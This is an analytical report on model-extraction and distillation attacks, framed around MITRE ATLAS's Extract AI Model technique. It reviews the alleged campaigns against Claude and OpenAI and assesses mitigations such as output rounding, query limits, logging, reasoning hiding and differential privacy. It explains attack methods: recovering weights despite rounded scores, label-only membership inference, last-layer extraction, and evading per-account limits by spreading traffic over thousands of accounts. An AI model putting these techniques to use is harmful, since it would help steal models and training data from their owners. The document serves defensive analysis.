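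The Berkeley researchers collected 4.5 million translations, more than Moonshot AI's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. But an exchange with Claude can include a long piece of reasoning or a whole computer program, so the copy may learn far more from each one than from a translated sentence.

Some of the queries also went beyond the procedure in the ATLAS definition, which uses the target's answers as labels for training the copy. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, so the company could train on reasoning as well as answers. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training favours those with high grades. Using Claude's grades this way trains the model to meet Claude's standards without necessarily teaching it to write like Claude.

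Anthropic attributes the campaigns with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The evidence is detailed, but the post summarises it without the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

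Anthropic's post doesn't report any tests of the resulting models. Wallace and colleagues trained their copies themselves, so they could report how close the copies came to the originals, but Anthropic saw only the queries. It therefore has evidence that the companies collected Claude's outputs, but not of how much those outputs improved their models. Anthropic's claim that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on extraction from American models may be right, but the number of exchanges can't establish it.

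How far this differs from normal business is also disputed. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", since AI companies routinely make smaller models from their own larger ones. Fortune described the allegation as a violation of corporate law, while Anthropic's post refers more narrowly to its terms of service and regional restrictions. ATLAS goes further than the post by labeling the result AI Intellectual Property Theft. Breaking a service's terms is not the same as stealing intellectual property, and ATLAS gives no legal analysis connecting the two.

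### One method under two tactics

In all three cases, someone collected a model's outputs and trained another model on them. MITRE files only the Claude campaigns under Extract AI Model. In a fourth case (AML.CS0014), researchers used the same method to attack Kaspersky's malware detector. They scanned a collection of files with the detector, labeled each file with the detector's verdict and trained a model on the labels. The July 2026 release classifies the copying as follows:

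| Case | Target | Outputs collected | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0005 | Google, Bing and Systran translation | Text | Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) | AI Attack Staging |
| AML.CS0008 | Proofpoint email filter | Scores | Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) | AI Attack Staging |
| AML.CS0014 | Kaspersky malware detector | Verdicts | Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) | AI Attack Staging |
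| AML.CS0056 | Claude | Text | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Exfiltration |

A reasonable argument for sorting attacks by purpose is that defenders can use an attacker's goal to predict what comes next. A company whose email filter is copied should expect malicious emails designed to get past it, and the owner of a copied chatbot should expect a cheaper competitor. The Proofpoint case fits this scheme well, since the researchers used their copy to evade the filter and ATLAS lists no theft.

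MITRE also lists intellectual property theft as a step in the translation case, right after the training of the copies and before the attacks on the services. The case has no Extract AI Model step, even though MITRE's definition of intellectual property theft names that technique as the way to steal a model through queries. Wallace and colleagues showed that the same copies could be used as a rival product or to test attacks.

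While the queries are arriving, it is also hard for a company to tell what the sender plans to do with the answers, and the sender may not have decided. The research literature calls both uses model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues list avoiding fees and evading detection as two motives for it.

MITRE also applies the rule inconsistently. In AML.CS0007, researchers rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from its public documentation, without querying it. ATLAS describes the danger as misuse of the rebuilt model, not an attack on the original. MITRE still places the case under AI Attack Staging, because ATLAS has no technique for copying a model without queries when the copy itself is the goal.

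The 2020 draft reserved "stealing" for copies about as faithful as the original, a rule that would classify the cases very differently. The translation copies would best fit this definition, because their closeness to the originals has been measured. There is no such measurement for the Claude campaigns, the one case that MITRE files as extraction.

A better solution would be a single technique that covers copying a model through queries and can serve more than one tactic. MITRE already does this with Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), which appears under Initial Access in one case study, Defense Evasion in another and Impact in the translation case. With a single copying technique, analysts could record what the attacker did straight away and add the purpose once they knew it.

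### Counting incidents

PromptRiskDB's *Extract AI Model*, a copy of the ATLAS entry from May 2026, lists only the Claude campaigns as a case. Counting cases by the method used gives at least four: the Claude campaigns, the translation services, Proofpoint and Kaspersky.

Researchers carried out the three extra cases, so the number of real attacks doesn't change. But the split does affect the maturity ratings. Train Proxy via Replication is rated only Demonstrated, so a company that runs a spam filter might conclude that no real attacker copies models this way, even though the Claude campaigns used the same method at scale. A merged technique would be rated Realized, which could lead the company to believe that criminals have copied filters in order to evade them, though none of these four cases shows that.

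Even the single real case can be counted as more than one incident. MITRE treats the Claude campaigns as one case study, although Anthropic describes three campaigns by three companies. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. The total is one if an analyst counts case studies, three if they count companies accused of copying, and four if they also count DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's models separately from its use of Claude. To count fairly, an analyst should search for all three identifiers in the table above and record separately who copied which model and whether it was a test.

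## How well do the mitigations that ATLAS recommends work?

In release 2026.07, MITRE ATLAS links five mitigations to AML.T0024 or its sub-techniques.

| Mitigation | What the operator does | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| AML.M0002, Predictive AI Output Obfuscation | Returns less detailed outputs | The three sub-techniques |
| AML.M0004, Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate | Caps the number of queries | AML.T0024 and all three sub-techniques |
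| AML.M0019, access controls in production | Checks who is using the model | AML.T0024 only |
| AML.M0024, telemetry logging | Records queries and answers | AML.T0024 and all three sub-techniques |
| AML.M0035, staged attacks | Tries the attacks on its own model | AML.T0024 and all three sub-techniques |

MITRE has renamed the first two mitigations, which used to be "Passive AI Output Obfuscation" and "Restrict Number of AI Model Queries". The new name of AML.M0002 limits it to predictive AI, which outputs a category or a number. But MITRE still links it to three sub-techniques that are labeled as applying to generative and agentic AI too.

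Guardrails (AML.M0020), which filter a model's inputs and outputs, would be the obvious way to fill that gap, but MITRE links them to LLM Data Leakage and not to AML.T0024.

MITRE makes modest claims for these measures. It says logging "can help identify" whether someone has taken sensitive data, though possibly after the fact, and that query limits "regulate" how much an attacker can learn. ATLAS gives techniques maturity ratings, but it doesn't grade how well a mitigation works against a given technique.

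### Less detailed scores

MITRE suggests four ways to obfuscate outputs. The operator can show fewer results, such as only the most likely category, or use coarser labels, such as "benign" and "malignant" instead of forty diagnoses. The operator can also round the scores or use randomized smoothing, which usually means running the model on several randomly altered copies of an input and combining the answers. Smoothing blurs small differences between inputs.

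Rounding does spoil the simplest attack. In the logistic example from the previous section, three exact scores gave away the weights 1 and −2. If the API rounds to one decimal place, 0.731 becomes 0.7 and 0.119 becomes 0.1, so the attacker calculates:

w₁ = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

w₂ = ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ −2.20

For the input (3, 1), this copy gives a probability of 0.585 when the true one is 0.731.

But the attacker can recover the lost precision with more queries. With x₂ at 0, the rounded score changes from 0.5 to 0.6 at x₁ ≈ 0.20, where the true probability is 0.55, and from 0.7 to 0.8 at x₁ ≈ 1.10, where it is 0.75. The log-odds at those two points are also about 0.20 and 1.10, so the weight on x₁ must be 1 and the bias 0. Finding each point by testing midpoints takes about a dozen queries, so rounding increases the number of queries the attack needs from three to a few dozen.

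Rounding scores works better against some kinds of inversion. In their 2015 face-recognition experiment, Fredrikson and colleagues found that their attack produced no image once they rounded scores to the nearest 0.1, because rounding removed the small changes in score that the attack relied on.

Obfuscation is most clearly worthwhile when nobody needs the output. Proofpoint's email headers included a score from 1 to 999 that customers presumably didn't need. Researchers used that score as the label to train their copy of the model, and removing it from the headers would have denied them that label.

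### What labels alone still reveal

Even if an operator removes scores altogether, attackers can still copy the model's decisions, as the previous section showed. They can also use labels to infer whether a record was in the training set. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr, Carlini and Papernot, 2021) replaces the missing score with a measure of how consistently the label stays the same when the record is altered. The attacker makes slightly altered versions of a record, for example by shifting a photograph by a few pixels, and checks whether the label changes. Labels tend to survive larger changes when the model was trained on the record. For example, if a photograph keeps its label in 19 of 20 alterations and similar photographs average 12, it is more likely to have been in the training set.

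The label-only attack was about as effective as attacks that used scores. It also got through what the researchers call "confidence masking" defences, which hide or distort the scores but still let the model leak information through its labels. Only differential privacy, which adds noise during training, and a strong penalty on large weights meaningfully reduced the leakage. Both defences change the model itself, so neither is a form of AML.M0002, which changes only the output that the operator shows.

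The label-only attack needs many queries for each record, while a score-based attack may need only one. Hiding scores and limiting queries therefore work better together than either does alone.

### When the output is text

A chat or translation service that returns only text has no scores to round. Wallace and colleagues copied three translation services using only their text output, so three of MITRE's four suggestions would have had no effect on the attack. The fourth, smoothing, has no standard procedure for translations.

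"Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems" also proposes a defence. For each sentence, the service generates many possible translations and returns one that is close to its best translation but would push a copy's training in a different direction. This lowered the quality of the copies and the success rate of attacks based on them, but it also gave every honest customer slightly worse translations and slowed the service down.

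In a September 2026 joint advisory on campaigns by Chinese AI companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended a more selective version, in which American AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Ordinary customers would still get full-quality answers, but any whom the company suspects by mistake would get worse ones without knowing it. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so some of the altered data would probably never reach the training set.

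Some language-model services return probabilities, so their operators have more to withhold. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can use these probabilities to recover part of the model. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions, however long they are. If h were 2, every list would be a combination of the same two lists. An attacker who collects more than h lists can count the directions to find h and work out the matrix up to a change of coordinates.

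The API returned only the few highest probabilities, but it also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, which exposed the rest. For under $20, the researchers recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, which had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. That layer is a small part of each model, not a working copy.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. This is probably the best evidence for output restriction, because the companies removed a specific combination of features that few customers needed. But the researchers estimated that forbidding that combination would make the attack about ten times as expensive, so it would still be possible.

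### Hiding the reasoning

In 2026 the largest AI companies applied the same idea to the long reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The companies now show users a summary of that reasoning or hide it entirely.

Anthropic tested how much this matters by training student models on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point gap is large, but its importance depends on what the students scored before training. Summaries taught them almost nothing if they started at 70%, but gave them most of the benefit of the full reasoning if they started at 40%.

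O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning in coding and defensive security work.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise AI agents, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. He concedes that the reasoning isn't fully reliable. His objection is serious for anyone who lets an agent delete files or spend money, and it means that hiding the reasoning harms customers more than rounding a score does.

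### Query limits

A query limit works only if the attack needs many queries and the attacker can't easily get more accounts. The table below uses figures from earlier sections to show how many accounts an attacker would need if each could send 1,000 queries in total.

| Attack | Queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one record for membership, with scores | As few as 1 | 1 |
| Copying a two-outcome logistic model | 41 on average | 1 |
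| Reconstructing one face through the API | About 20,600 | 21 |
| Copying a translation service | About 4.5 million | 4,500 |
| The Claude campaigns | Over 16 million | 16,000 |

The limit would do nothing against the first two attacks. It would be a nuisance for someone reconstructing faces, who would need 21 accounts per face. The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude already had more accounts than the table requires, and averaged only about 670 exchanges per account.

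To cut those campaigns to a tenth of their size, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to about 67 exchanges, which a busy programmer could use up in a day. A few accounts may have been much more active than average, and a looser limit would have restricted those, but the companies could then have spread their traffic more evenly. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

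A campaign against OpenAI in July 2026 was even more spread out. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. No service could limit users to the resulting average of four prompts each over two days.

MITRE's description of AML.M0004 mentions the volume of queries "in a given period of time" but doesn't specify whether to count them per account or by some other unit. Limits would work better per verified organisation or payment method, because these are harder to multiply than accounts. That requires identity checks, so query limits depend heavily on access controls (AML.M0019). MITRE links access controls only to the parent technique, so a reader who looks up only Extract AI Model may miss them.

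### Logging and detection

Logs let an operator compare users. A pattern that would not look suspicious in four prompts from one user stands out when 4,000 users repeat it. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing, none of which it could have seen in a single account.

The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for heavy use of cheap subscriptions. They also recommend that model companies, cloud platforms and resellers share what they know, because campaigns switch between providers and some resellers remove details that identify users. None of the five mitigations linked to AML.T0024 covers such sharing.

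Detection can be slow. OpenAI dates the earliest activity in its case to 1 July and says it had "fully disrupted" the campaign by 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. These users may not all have belonged to one campaign. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot AI, but it published no technical evidence and told Johnson it was withholding details for security reasons.

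OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how attackers got the models to repeat protected reasoning in a form that users could read, without breaking into anything. OpenAI then banned their accounts, tightened its signup controls, expanded its monitoring and fixed the bug that had let reasoning from one conversation be read in another. The bug fix probably matters most, because it works no matter how many accounts an attacker has.

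Logs are much less useful against membership inference. The attacker may send a single ordinary photograph to a lesion classifier, which would look the same in the log as a patient's own query. MITRE gives the same one-sentence justification for logging against all three sub-techniques, but the evidence supports it only for extraction at scale.

### What the company figures measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported large improvements in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* cites "early evidence" that distillers were harvesting about 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a mix of model training, filters and enforcement similar to Anthropic's.

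| Company | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that distillers extract, relative to the earlier level | 100% | 1–10% |
| OpenAI | Success rate of in-house attacks on reasoning from earlier prompts | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Success rate of in-house attacks on reasoning in the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Anthropic's figure is about real attackers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as counting "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". The count can include only distillers Anthropic has recognised, and it leaves out ordinary answers, which are enough to train a copy. The figure's range is also wide, since an attacker left with 10% of the data has ten times as much as one left with 1%.

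OpenAI's figures compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra and come from staged attacks, which MITRE recommends in AML.M0035. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) describes the first pair of figures as averages across in-house tests. The second pair deserves less confidence because it comes from an automatically generated news item, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026).

If 16,000 prompts succeeded at these rates, the attacker would get about 8,640 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 32 from the newer one. But real attackers aren't limited to the methods in a company's test set, and OpenAI called the method used in July "novel".

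MITRE's list for AML.T0024 omits most of the defences behind these numbers. OpenAI's filters look for leaked reasoning in what its models send to outside tools, and its API drops protected reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. Anthropic has similar restrictions on editing a conversation, and a two-stage filter that blocks attempts to get at the reasoning. Filters like these are guardrails, so MITRE could update its list by linking AML.M0020 to Extract AI Model. The filters would still miss an attacker who collects only normal answers, because the text contains nothing unusual to detect.

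Anthropic says the filter's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and one request in 10,000 were an attack, then among 10 million requests the filter would flag about 10,000 innocent ones and at most 1,000 attacks, so banning an account after one flag would be unfair. Anthropic instead tightens the limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests. It reports that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

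The company also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that distillers will move to less protected models if its competitors don't do the same. If extraction from Claude falls, some of it may therefore have moved to other companies' models.

### Differential privacy

Unlike these measures, differential privacy changes what a model learns about the people in its training data. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. In the usual method, the developer caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise.

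The formal definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. For a training procedure M and any set of possible results S:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Practical versions allow a very small probability that the guarantee fails, which the figures below ignore. The inequality caps Λ, the likelihood ratio used in membership inference, at e^ε, whatever queries the attacker sends. It also limits the attack's true-positive rate to at most e^ε times its false-positive rate.

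| ε | Highest possible Λ | Highest probability of membership, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Most members an attack can identify at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 4.5 | 90 | 8% | 9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 75% | No limit |

At ε = 1, the attack on the unusual photograph, which had a Λ of 90, would be impossible. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows almost any attack, although real attacks usually do much worse than it permits. The protection also weakens when a record is repeated. Ten copies of the same text at ε = 1 get only the guarantee for ε = 10, so a much-quoted novel would have little protection.

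NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences, treats differential privacy as a main defence against membership inference and data reconstruction. The report adds that differential privacy offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model, and that it has done poorly against property inference. AML.T0024.000 covers both membership and property inference, so a developer who adopts differential privacy to defend against it could still be exposed to property inference.

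ATLAS does not link differential privacy, or any equivalent mitigation, to AML.T0024. The closest match is the phrase "privacy-preserving training" in the text that links staged attacks to membership inference. That text lists it as one of several improvements a developer might make after a test. The omission is significant because differential privacy is the only measure discussed here with a mathematical guarantee, which holds even if the attacker has unlimited queries and full access to the scores.

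The noise that differential privacy adds can make a model much less accurate. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues tried it on the warfarin model and simulated what would happen to patients. Settings strong enough to stop the attack made the recommended doses so inaccurate that they raised the risk of strokes, bleeding and death. A hospital in that position would do better to restrict who can query the model.
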